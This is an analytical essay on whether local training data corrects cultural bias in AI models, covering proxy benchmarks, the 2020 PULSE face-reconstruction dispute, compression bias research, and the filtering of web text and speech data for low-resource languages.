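# Cultural bias in AI models trained and tested on proxy data, and whether local data corrects it

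## The argument and what would count as evidence for it

Cultural bias in an AI model is a systematic difference in how well the model serves or represents one culture compared with another. For example, a speech recogniser might work for a newsreader in London but fail for a farmer in Bihar. AI models learn nearly everything they can do from examples, so people who notice such a difference tend to look at the examples first. They often find proxy data, which developers use in place of data about the people or quantity they care about because it is easier to get. Developers use English web pages to represent what the whole world writes, for instance, or an English-language exam translated into Swedish instead of a Swedish exam.

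One explanation of cultural bias is particularly popular with governments outside Europe and North America. According to this explanation, the technology is sound, the bias comes from how people collect and keep data, and data from the neglected culture will correct it.

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, made the argument briefly at a summit in Paris in February 2025. In a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office of India, Modi said that an app asked to draw someone writing with the left hand will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed writers dominate the training data. Modi's remedy was to build "quality data sets, free from biases". South Africa's justice minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi, made a more serious case to a law conference, as SAnews reported in *Kubayi addresses AI and the Law conference* (2026). Kubayi said that most AI learns from North American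 and Asian datasets, and that leaving out data that carries "our archives" perpetuates algorithmic bias. Kubayi cited bad machine translation of African languages as one consequence, but was more worried about legal software that lacks information about apartheid.

Jain and Thakur, of the office of the Indian government's Principal Scientific Adviser, make the argument at greater length in *Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models* (2026), a white paper that explains policy without committing the government to it. A foundation model is a large model that other developers adapt to many uses, so any bias in it can carry over into everything they build on it. Jain and Thakur write that foreign models risk under-representing India's languages and cultures, and that Indian models with more diverse training data would be "less biased".

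According to an essay from the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, the data is lopsided because most of it comes from the people who are easiest to measure, those who are often online and use smartphones for everything. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, traces the imbalance to an earlier cause, unequal access to electricity, data centres, digitised records and the internet.

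People who make this argument disagree about how much local data will reduce bias. India's Press Information Bureau expects a national dataset platform to "help reduce biases". The country's IT minister hoped that home-grown models would eliminate them, according to CIOTechOutlook's *India Advances AI Mission with Indigenous Models and Enhanced GPU Power*. An experiment in which local data reduced bias without eliminating it would support the bureau's expectation but contradict the minister's hope.

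### Three claims in one

The argument runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Bias is not inherent in the technology.
2. Its cause is how people collect and keep data.
3. Adding local data, meaning data that people of the culture concerned produced themselves, removes it.

The best support for the claim about the technology is a thought experiment. If the same program were trained mostly on Telugu text, it would presumably serve Telugu speakers best, because nothing in the method favours English specifically. But a method that minimises average error has a built-in tendency to favour whichever group supplies the most examples. *AI, cultural heritage and bias* (2024) adds that AI systems may amplify the bias already present in museum and archive collections. So the safest claim is only that the technology does not determine in advance which culture it will serve worse.

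Even if that much is true, the cause might lie somewhere other than data collection. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) catalogues more than forty possible sources of bias across six project stages, of which data collection is only one. Some bias, which the survey calls historical bias, arises even from perfectly measured and sampled data, because the world the data records was unjust. This complicates the case for Kubayi's archives. A complete and faithful file of South African court judgments from the apartheid decades would be fully local data, but a model that imitated it would reproduce the injustices of apartheid. Designers' choices can also cause bias, and a 2020 dispute over a face-reconstruction program concerned how much blame those choices deserve relative to the data.

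Even if the bias does come from how data was collected and kept, local data may not correct it. The data needed may be lost or may never have existed, and a curator cannot go back and record what nobody recorded. *Data is never raw* (Science Museum Group, 2023) calls every collection "inevitably biased" and a representative one an illusion. The local data that does exist can also contain prejudices of its own. According to Telecom Live's *Government tells IndiaAI developers to fix bias checks in AI models*, Indian officials have told the developers of government-backed models to test them for stereotypes about caste, gender, food and region, which suggests the officials do not think Indian data is enough to make a model fair to Indians.

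Nor would a successful cure prove the diagnosis. Aspirin relieves headaches that no shortage of aspirin caused.

Another objection concerns power. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, describes a "dataset fallacy", the assumption that a community is included once its language is in the training data, regardless of who decides how the data represents it and what counts as working. Nigatu (2026), in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, reports a similar view from participants in a workshop at an African machine-learning conference, who thought AI sovereignty efforts concentrate on data and neglect computing infrastructure, funding and economic returns to communities. These objections may well be right, but most of them do not bear directly on whether local data makes a model less biased, since a model could improve greatly in Hausa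 without Hausa speakers gaining any say over it. The exception is Olofsson's question about who defines "working", because whoever writes a test of the model has to decide what counts as working.

### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its billions of adjustable numbers determine those probabilities.

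Pre-training, the first and largest stage, sets most of these numbers. Developers feed in a very large collection of text. At each point the program predicts the next word, and the training procedure compares that prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the numbers to make the actual word slightly more probable. Nobody needs to label anything, because the text already contains the correct answers. If most passages about breakfast mention toast, the program becomes likely to predict "toast" in a passage about breakfast.

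Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set, perhaps a few thousand questions with good answers. Preference tuning is fine-tuning on human judgements. The model produces two answers, a person picks the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. "Adding local data" might therefore mean adding billions of words of new text, a few thousand worked examples, or judgements from a local panel, and success with one is weak evidence about the others.

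Few organisations can afford to pre-train a large model, so many adapt an existing one, called the base model. A regional model is one built or adapted for a single country, region or language. Governments often call their regional models "sovereign".

A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of questions or tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and a score, usually the percentage right. The World Bank compares a training data set to a textbook; in that analogy, the benchmark is the exam. Jain and Thakur note that without benchmarks regulators cannot meaningfully compare models or set a minimum standard. Developers also use the scores to decide which version of a model to keep, so a flaw in the test can lead to a flaw in the product.

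### What developers borrow

Proxy data gets into this process as examples, as labels or as tests, and the repair differs in each case.

Borrowed examples are text, pictures or recordings from one population that stand in for another's. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, using terms from a review by Cirillo and colleagues, call it representation bias when part of the range of inputs is under-represented. The popular argument is about this kind of bias, and the obvious thing to try is adding more local material.

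When labels are borrowed, the material may be entirely local, but the judgement on it comes from elsewhere. For example, essays by Nigerian pupils might be marked by a British examiner, or by a program trained on British marking. The survey calls this measurement bias, which occurs when the recorded features or labels are proxies for the ideal ones. Adding more Nigerian essays marked the same way would only teach the model the British standard more thoroughly.

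A proxy benchmark is a borrowed test, such as a translated exam. It produces evaluation bias, which means that the benchmark does not represent the population the model is for. A native benchmark is written from the start in the language and place it is meant to cover. A benchmark's label does not reliably show which kind it is. Among the Indian benchmarks that Jain and Thakur list, MILU draws on regional and state examinations and covers local history, festivals and law, whereas IndicGenBench extends existing benchmarks into Indian languages.

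Olofsson describes UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark with test queries written by 155 experts in six African countries. Its results indicated that English-centred benchmarks systematically overestimate how safe models are in other languages.

### What "bias" can measure

"Biased" covers at least three measurable things.

One kind of evidence is a gap in accuracy, measured by comparing scores on comparable tasks for two cultures or languages. SAHARA, a 2025 benchmark that Olofsson cites, covers 517 African languages and 16 kinds of task. It revealed a pronounced gap between English and most of these languages, including widely spoken ones such as Hausa and Oromo. Its creators attribute the gap to unequal data resulting from policy, not to linguistic complexity. That supports the claim about the cause, but a gap alone cannot show that new data would close it. The tasks also have to be equally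 hard in both languages, which is difficult to guarantee.

Another is a preference for a different culture's content. The tester leaves a choice open, such as a name for a character or a dish for a wedding, and counts how often the model picks something foreign to the setting. No single answer is wrong, so the bias shows only as a pattern across many answers. Someone also has to decide which choices fit the setting.

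The last is distance from a population's recorded opinions. The tester asks the model questions from an opinion survey, often the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs and values, and compares its answers with those of a country's respondents. If 80% of respondents agree with a statement and the model agrees half the time, the distance is 30 percentage points. A smaller distance is not necessarily better, since a population's opinions will include its prejudices.

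People easily confuse these meanings. In one sentence, MLCommons writes that models reflect Western values, which concerns opinions, and that they give more robust and nuanced answers about the Global North, which is closer to accuracy. A model could pass every state examination in India and still name the heroine of every story Emily. Local data might correct one of these faults without correcting the other.

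### Two regions and one question

Suppose people in region A answer yes to a question 80% of the time, and people in region B answer yes 20% of the time. A model learns from 90 answers from A and 10 from B, and nothing in the data indicates which region an answer came from. The model can only learn the overall rate, which is 74% (72 yeses from A plus 2 from B). Its prediction is 6 percentage points too low for A and 54 points too high for B.

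Now the developers follow the argument and collect 80 more answers from B. With 90 answers from each region, the overall rate is 50%, and the model is 30 points off for both regions.

| Training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 from A, 10 from B, regions indistinguishable | 74% | 74% | 6 | 54 |
| 90 from each, regions indistinguishable | 50% | 50% | 30 | 30 |
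| 90 from each, regions distinguishable | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 90 from each, B's labels copied from A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 60 |

The local data removed the bias in one sense, because the gap between the regions fell from 48 points to zero. But the average error across the two regions is still 30 points, and no mixture of answers from the two regions can lower it. If *s* is the share of answers that come from B, the prediction is 80 − 60*s*, the error for A is 60*s*, and the error for B is 60 − 60*s*. The two errors always add up to 60, so extra data from B only moves error from B to A.

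Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski call this aggregation bias, which means using one model for groups that behave differently. The model can avoid it by telling the regions apart, for example from the language of the question or a place name. It can then learn a rate of 80% for one region and 20% for the other. More data does help at that point, because a rate estimated from 10 answers is typically off by about 13 percentage points through chance alone, and one estimated from 90 answers by about 4. Real language models can tell regions apart only some of the time. A question in Telugu gives a strong hint about who is asking, while a question in English from Lagos may give almost none.

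In the last row of the table, somebody has filled in B's answers by copying A's pattern. The model now predicts 80% for B, which is 60 points off, and a million more such answers would not reduce that error. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski cite the general principle, from older work on research methods, that a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error.

### What a fair test needs

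If the developers also copied the test's answer key from region A, the model in the last row would get a perfect score for region B, and a model that had correctly learned 20% would appear to be 60 points off. A borrowed test can therefore hide a bias and make its correction look like an error. A fair test needs a native benchmark, or at least an answer key from the people concerned. Jain and Thakur support this requirement for practical reasons. They say global benchmarks under-test India's many scripts, its dialects and the common practice of writing one language in another's script.

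Scoring also matters, because a benchmark that records only the model's most likely answer would give "yes" for region B whether the model predicted 74% or 51%, and so would miss most of the change.

The right comparison for a regional model is with the base model it was adapted from, on the same questions. Comparing it with a well-known foreign model mixes the effect of local data with differences in size, age and the developers' methods. The base model is still an imperfect control, because the adapted model has had more training overall as well as more local training. A stricter experiment would train a second copy of the base model on the same amount of additional text from elsewhere. A regional model built from scratch has no base model, so the best substitute is probably a foreign model of similar size and date.

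Finally, the tester has to check how the model's results changed for everyone else. In the invented example, region A's error rose from 6 points to 30, but a report that covered only region B would have shown a clear success. A similar trade-off occurs in practice. *Studies explore challenges of AI for low-resource languages* (Tech Brew, 2025) describes the "curse of multilinguality", in which models that cover many languages perform less well, and lack cultural context, in any one of them. The people left worse off may also live in the country the new data is supposed to serve, since "Indian data" can come mostly from some groups of Indians. Indic-Bias, another benchmark on Jain and Thakur's list, tests for stereotypes about 85 Indian identity groups.

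## The 2020 dispute over a face-reconstruction program

Researchers at Duke University built a program called PULSE to turn blurred faces into sharp ones. In June 2020 a Twitter user posted its reconstruction of a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. Obama was easy to recognise in the pixelated version, but PULSE had produced a white man. According to VentureBeat, it also turned Muhammad Ali white and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair.

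Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data for racial bias in PULSE, the face-reconstruction program. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected. The dispute concerned race rather than culture, but it raises the same causal question as the argument about local data, and PULSE is simple enough that one can mostly work out the answer.

### How PULSE makes a face

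At its most extreme tested setting, *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) turns a picture 16 pixels wide into one 1,024 pixels wide, producing about 4,096 pixels for each pixel of input. Blurring destroys information, so a vast number of different faces would shrink to the same small picture. Earlier programs learned to minimise the average error per pixel, so they tended to output something like the average of all those faces, which looked smooth and vague. PULSE instead picks a single sharp face.

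It gets its faces from StyleGAN, a generator that researchers at Nvidia had trained on photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 numbers into a face, and different numbers give a different face. PULSE searches through the possibilities as follows:

1. It starts from random numbers and generates a face.
2. It shrinks that face to the size of the blurred input and measures how far apart the two small pictures are.
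3. It adjusts the numbers slightly to bring them closer, and repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds.
4. If the shrunken face now matches the input closely enough, it outputs the full-size version.

PULSE uses only numbers from the range in which StyleGAN makes realistic faces, and it does not check whether the face belongs to the right person. Its criterion is that a face should look real and match the input image when shrunk, so the white face it produced for Obama counted as a correct answer. Menon and colleagues describe the output as imaginary people and recommend the face version only as an art project.

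The team's original tests had not revealed the problem. On CelebA HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs used as a proxy for faces in general, PULSE found a match every time, and 40 human raters gave its faces an average of 3.60 out of 5, against 3.74 for real photographs. After the Obama picture appeared, the team added a section on bias to the paper, noting that CelebA HQ is almost 90% white and that researchers might fail to notice bias because the field had accepted the dataset as its standard benchmark.

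### What LeCun and Gebru claimed

LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said PULSE made everyone look white because its generator had learned from mostly white faces. He added that if someone trains exactly the same system on a dataset from Senegal, "everyone will look African".

LeCun's remark about Senegal is the strongest part of his case because it describes an experiment. If the same program were trained on different photographs, the bias should reverse. That result would show that the bias toward white faces does not come from the code. LeCun thought this was typical of modern systems, according to a record of the exchange in The Gradient, an AI magazine. Engineers used to choose by hand which features of an image a program would use, and so built in their own assumptions. Deep networks learn their features from raw pixels, which in LeCun's view leaves data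 as the primary source of bias. He preferred to correct it by showing the network each category equally often during training.

Gebru answered that she was "sick of this framing" (Synced, 2020) and told LeCun, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed him to a tutorial she had given with a colleague. In the replies that The Gradient reproduces, she did not deny that PULSE's training photographs were mostly of white people. O'Reilly's *Power, Harms, and Data* interprets her objection to mean that a statistical account, even a correct one, obscures larger issues behind the training set. One such issue might be why researchers in the field had been satisfied with a benchmark whose faces were almost 90% white.

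LeCun then said that he had been talking about this particular case, and that he would have written "only when" if he had meant that data was the only cause. He listed five causes of bias: data, features, model architecture, training objective, and deployment. Within about a day, neither of them was arguing that data explained everything. They still disagreed about how much the other causes matter, but by then most of the argument was about LeCun's tone, and he soon left Twitter.

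Some of the bystanders had better technical objections. One pointed out that showing the network each category equally often is itself an algorithmic choice. Another, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, argued that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone white if it minimised average error, while more people might look black if it minimised median error. His example seems to me doubtful on its own terms, since

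 if 70 of every 100 faces that fit a blur are light at some pixel, the median there is fully light and the average is a little darker. But his general point is right: the same photographs can give different faces under a different rule.

### Photographs, generator or search?

Menon and colleagues checked several places where the bias might have entered. They let PULSE search a different range of StyleGAN's inputs, which made no apparent difference. They also ran it from many more random starting points, in case the search was missing suitable faces, but that did not help. Finally, they measured how often it found any match, using 100 faces from each of seven groups in a more varied collection. It succeeded in 79.2% of attempts on Black faces, 83.4% on white faces and 90.2% on Latino faces. White faces had the second-lowest rate of the seven groups, so failed searches cannot explain the bias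 toward white faces.

That left StyleGAN. An earlier audit, which Menon and colleagues quote, had classified 72.6% of its generated faces as white and 10.1% as Black.

This mostly supports LeCun, since it rules out the parts that the Duke team designed as the source of the bias. But it does not fully separate the effect of the Flickr photographs from that of the generator. Generators like StyleGAN can ignore some of the variety in their training data, and Menon and colleagues say this may have made the imbalance worse. They also did not retrain StyleGAN on different faces, so LeCun's prediction about Senegal remained untested.

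*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) came closer to running it, using pictures of animals. PULSE was given a generator trained on pictures, exactly half of them of cats. It then appeared to meet all three of the paper's fairness criteria, except when the input was a single pixel. The paper recommends posterior sampling instead, which picks an image at random according to how probable each one is given the blurred input. This method appeared to meet the criteria even with a single pixel.

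Both the data and the method matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a blurred picture is five times as likely to come from a Black face as from a white one. StyleGAN makes white faces about 7.2 times as often as Black ones, so the odds still favour a white face by about 7.2 to 5. The face the program produces then depends on its rule for choosing one.

| Faces the generator makes | Always return the more probable group | Draw at random by probability |
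|---|---|---|
| 7.2 white for each Black | White every time | White 59% of the time |
| Equal numbers | Black every time | White 17% of the time |

PULSE follows neither rule exactly, because it keeps whichever match its search reaches. But in the table, balancing the data alone can reverse the result, and changing the program alone can reduce the error. The rule that does worst with uneven data does best with balanced data, so no fixed share of the error can be attributed to the data or to the program. Later developers have worked on both. One system in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) combines more even sampling of the training examples with changes to the training objective.

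### Hooker's case that design matters

The fullest argument against blaming data alone came from Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain. Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, first explains why data is hard to fix. Developers would have to know in advance which characteristics matter and have reliable labels for them. Racial categories differ from one dataset to the next, people often find requests for such information intrusive, and a model can reconstruct a missing label from other clues. Hooker argues that the data will therefore stay imperfect, and that design choices affect how much harm the imperfections do.

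Some of these choices can affect groups unequally even though they seem neutral. Networks tend to learn rare and difficult examples late in training, so stopping early reduces accuracy most on those examples. Hooker also cites work in which privacy-protection techniques reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Tokenization, the step that cuts text into pieces for a language model, can disadvantage a language no matter how much text developers collect in it.

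Hooker's own experiments concern compression, which makes a network small enough for a device such as a phone. Pruning is a form of compression that sets most of the network's adjustable numbers to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the network lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the rate at which it wrongly called men blond rose by 49.5% relative to the unpruned network, compared with 6.3% for women.

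Those percentages are striking partly because the men's rate was so low to begin with. Applying all the reported relative changes to the original rates gives a more mixed picture:

| Error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond, but missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

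Pruning raised the network's miss rate by more percentage points for blond women than for blond men, while total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The evidence that pruning widens disparities is stronger for age, since errors rose by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men. Hooker and colleagues also found that the pictures on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed came disproportionately from under-represented groups. But the largest disparity in the table existed before pruning, when the full network already missed nearly two thirds of blond men.

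*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that developers can compress a network by removing up to 90% of its connections without making it more biased, if they use suitable training and pruning methods. This suggests that pruning isn't inherently unfair, but it supports Hooker's broader claim, because it means that how developers prune a network affects its bias.

Design choices like these also affect attempts to add local data. Fine-tuning is one way to add it, but *Bias in the Machine?*, a philosophical paper that builds on Hooker's argument, cites research in which fine-tuning made bias worse.

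### Does design hurt only where data is uneven?

*The Fight for Ethics in AI's Lossy Compression Problem*, a 2021 blog post, counters that nobody in the Twitter argument showed that PULSE was biased independently of its training data. It argues that in all the supposed examples of biased models, including Hooker's, the model keeps what is common in its data and discards what is rare. The post implies that such a model would have nothing to discard if nothing in its data were rare.

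This description seems right for PULSE and the blond celebrities, but it is less convincing for an earlier set of experiments. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the network reduced overall accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, but 637 classes did significantly better or worse than that average change would predict, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains. Because the classes are roughly equal in size, the number of photographs in each is unlikely to explain these differences.

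The difficulty of the pictures explains more of it. Human reviewers judged that 44% of the pictures most sensitive to pruning required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Many of the sensitive pictures also showed several objects or had a wrong label. So even with equal numbers of examples, a group could presumably lose more from compression if the distinctions that matter to it are finer. Counting difficult pictures as a rare kind of picture would make the uneven-data explanation untestable, because "uneven data" would then cover almost any difference between examples.

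Some designs also create the unevenness themselves. Many recommendation systems suggest whatever similar users have liked. A new film has no ratings, so the system does not recommend it, and it then gets few ratings. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes this design as introducing a selection bias into its own data. A set of ratings can become lopsided this way even if it was fair when the developer started.

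### Two disputed words

In a philosophical paper, Stinson argues that people in this controversy often mean different things by "algorithm". Calling an algorithm biased sounds silly if the word means a piece of pure mathematics, but a whole system in use, including its operators and institutions, can obviously be biased. Stinson prefers a meaning in between, a set of rules for a particular task.

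In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, a method that is harmless in most tasks, and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. No training data was involved, so better data would not have prevented the delay.

"Bias" is ambiguous too. It can mean a statistical tendency or an unfair disadvantage, and either can occur without the other. LeCun had to explain that he was not using a third, technical sense, which refers to the assumptions any learning method needs before it sees data. Stinson also separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. In his first tweet, LeCun said where PULSE's bias was located, while Gebru was talking about harms and whose expertise counted, so they were largely answering different questions. But Stinson is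 a little unfair to LeCun in presenting him as blaming only people or data, since his later list included architecture and objectives.

Even with clearer terms, some cases remain ambiguous. When Britain cancelled its 2020 school-leaving exams, a model adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not award it to anyone there. Stinson attributes this bias to the model, because the historical records were complete. But those records were also proxy data, used in place of exams that these pupils never sat, so it is equally accurate to attribute the bias to the data. Filtering web text is similarly ambiguous, since developers might reasonably call it either data collection or design.

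### Which of the three claims survives

LeCun's Senegal example and the experiment with cats support a weak form of the claim that bias is not inherent in the technology. PULSE has no built-in preference for white faces, but it tends to favour whichever faces its generator makes most often.

The claim that bias comes from how people collect and keep data explains PULSE well but is not a reliable general rule. Toronto's class lists are one counterexample. Biased decisions can also produce data that leads a program to favor the group they disadvantaged. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) gives the example of managers who discriminate against African-American applicants and so hire only exceptional ones. A program trained on the performance of the managers' employees would learn that African-American hires do unusually well, and would choose more of them than if the managers had been fair.

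The claim that local data removes bias is the weakest, as LeCun's own example shows. A version of PULSE trained only on photographs from Senegal would presumably work well in Dakar but reconstruct Norwegians' faces as African. As with the two invented regions, adding photographs from both places would fix this only if PULSE could tell which place a photograph came from. Given only one pixel, PULSE failed even when its training data was balanced.

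## How text and speech are collected, filtered and kept

PULSE could only produce faces like those its generator had learned, and a language model similarly depends on its training text. Before training on web text, developers copy pages, guess each page's language, discard pages that look bad and remove duplicates. A choice at any of these steps can remove most of a small language's text or fill its collection with text in another language.

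### From crawl to training set

A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers start from the copies published by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. These copies reflect the web's uneven mix of languages. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) puts African languages at less than 0.5% of one large web collection. Wikipedia has active editions in 341 languages, and the 53 African ones together hold less than 5% of its articles. The number of speakers does not fully explain these differences. Afrikaans has more text than Swahili in both the web collection and Wikipedia, although Swahili is the most widely spoken indigenous African language.

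Software then labels each page with a language. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular tools on web text in 109 languages, which more than eighty volunteers had labelled in languages they knew. Most tools had F1 scores only in the 60s out of 100, even on the languages they were built for. F1 falls when a tool misses text in a language or wrongly assigns other text to it. GlotLID, one of the best tools, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on web text, though the two tests cover different sets of languages.

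For most small languages, the only text available for training language identification tools is religious. GlotLID, one such tool, also tends to select religious pages from the web, so a language's collection can end up resembling scripture. The tools may perform worse than their scores suggest, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing tools to find candidate pages, so volunteers never saw text that no tool recognised. Even a correct language label doesn't show whether a page is a translation, which matters particularly for Arabic and Indian languages.

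Rare languages also have an arithmetical problem. Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages, and a tool finds 90% of the pages in any given language but wrongly assigns 0.01% of all other pages to that language. For a rare language, that error adds about 100,000 wrong pages.

| | Small language | Large language |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Pages the tool finds | 9,000 | 90 million |
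| Other pages wrongly included | about 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Share of the collection that is correct | 8% | 99.9% |

The tool is equally good at both languages, but 92% of the pages it collects for the small language are in the wrong language. If a language makes up a share *p* of all pages, and the tool finds a share *r* of them and wrongly includes a share *f* of the rest, the correct share of the collection is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For 90% of the small language's collection to be correct, the tool could wrongly include only one in a million pages from other languages, a hundredth of the rate in this invented example. The example's rate is not pessimistic, since Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an average of 0.006% for GlotLID across 1,351 languages, on text that was mostly cleaner than the web.

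### What auditors found in the collections

Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) report in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* that Kreutzer and colleagues checked 100 random examples from each of 205 language collections in 2022. In two large sets of translated sentences, fewer than half the examples were correct for most language pairs, and some pairs had no correct examples. Kreutzer and colleagues warned of "representation washing", in which a dataset gets credit for including a language that it barely contains. The Māori part of multilingual C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, was also of poor quality and often mislabelled, according to *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from New Zealand's University of Waikato.

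Signoroni and Rychlý repeated the exercise for Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland with about 3.5 million speakers. A native speaker read 100 examples from each collection.

| Collection | How it was made | Listed size | Usable share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, Lombard–English | Web scraping | 8.7 million pairs | 1% |
| CulturaX | Web scraping | 4,793 texts | 7% |
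| HPLT 3.0 | Web scraping | 1.6 million texts | 12% |
| Glot500 | Web scraping | 342,000 texts | 45% |
| OLDI Seed, Lombard–English | Human curation | 6,193 pairs | 99% |

Much of the HPLT sample was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese, as expected from the arithmetic above. Glot500 included car advertisements in Romanian.

A sample of 100 is small, so the true share of good pairs in NLLB could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 5%. If it is 1%, NLLB still contains some 87,000 good pairs, far more than the curated collection does. But nobody has a reliable way to pick them out automatically, so they are of little use.

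The curated collections are accurate, but about two thirds or more of the text in each follows western Lombard spelling conventions. Much of the rest uses a system designed for all varieties of Lombard, but its users also seem to be mostly western speakers, and there is almost no usable text in eastern varieties. Replacing the scraped text with curated text would therefore fix the accuracy problem but do little to improve coverage of the eastern varieties spoken in Brescia and Bergamo.

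### Filters, blocklists and duplicates

After sorting by language, developers usually filter for quality. A common method is to give a classifier examples of good text, such as encyclopedia articles, and keep the pages that most resemble them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher ratings to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

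*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that using a different random sample of examples to define quality changed which subjects a filter for multilingual training data kept. Changing the sample also affected the finished model's performance more than the randomness in training the model did.

Filtering may still benefit neglected languages. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, filtered Romanian text by features such as educational value and topic, and the resulting models did better on several benchmarks. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a stricter test in German, in which models trained several times over on a small, heavily filtered collection consistently beat models trained once on a larger, less filtered one. According to the paper,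 the approach could in principle extend to other languages, but German has a great deal of text to filter. A model can also improve on benchmarks while losing dialect or local subject matter, if the benchmarks do not cover them.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that small sets of excellent text are too uniform to train on. This seems a sensible compromise. For Lombard, where most scraped text is noise, removing it is clearly more urgent than selecting excellent text.

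Blocklists are cruder filters. The one used for the original English C4 removed any page containing a word from a list of mostly obscene or sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Dodge, Sap and colleagues, reports that the list removed 42% of documents in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English. A program assigned the dialects, so the percentages are approximate, but labeling errors would not easily explain so large a gap. These are old figures for one collection, and developers who use other lists or none will get different results.

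Finally, developers remove duplicates so that a model does not train on the same page thousands of times. This helps small languages less than one might hope, because texts built from one template can be nearly worthless as language data without being exact copies. Duplicates had already been removed from CulturaX, yet 93% of the Lombard sample was boilerplate, almost all of it written by Wikipedia bots about towns and public transport stops.

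Duplicates can also make test results unreliable if the same sentence appears in both the training and test data. *AfroScope* (2026), a project on identifying African languages, prevented this by removing repeated sentences before dividing its data. This precaution matters most where text is scarce. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues suspect that some tools score well on Bible text partly because they were trained on Bible text.

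This evidence supports the claim that bias comes from how people collect and keep data, if collecting includes sorting. But adding more data may not correct the bias. For example, scraping ten times as much Lombard data would mostly add noise.

### Speech in public archives

Speech recognition needs recordings with matching transcripts, which parliaments and broadcasters produce routinely. For *WorldSpeech*, Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gathered about 65,000 hours of such recordings in 76 languages. They then fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, separately for each language they tested.

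The usual measure of speech recognition accuracy is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 words spoken. It can exceed 100 because a program may add words that nobody said. Across 21 languages, the rate fell by an average of 60.8% relative to its starting value.

| Language | Errors per 100 words, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 295 | 51 |
| Hausa | 136 | 35 |
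| Shona | 127 | 46 |
| Khmer | 158 | 19 |
| Punjabi | about 100 | about 80 |

This is good evidence that more data in a language can greatly reduce an accuracy gap. The comparison is with the base model. For 16 of the languages, the test recordings came from an unrelated collection, and errors still fell by 58.3%. Asonitis and colleagues did not train a control version on the same number of hours in other languages, but extra English is very unlikely to have improved Whisper's Khmer much. Most of the improvement came from the first 200 hours, and little came after 500. Amharic transcripts still had an error for every second word, which is too many for them to be of much use.

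To match audio with official transcripts, the team had a program transcribe the audio and kept only segments where its transcript roughly matched the official one. A weakness of this method is that the languages the program transcribed worst yielded the least data. Retraining the program on the first batch and repeating the process tripled the usable hours of Burmese.

The people in the recordings are mostly educated adults speaking formally, so a farmer may benefit less from the data than a member of parliament. Europe and the Americas supplied 63% of the hours, while Africa, South Asia, the Pacific and Central Asia together supplied 12%. Some broadcasts came from US government-funded services such as Voice of America. Asonitis and colleagues add that many governments restrict access to recordings, publish no transcripts or take recordings offline.

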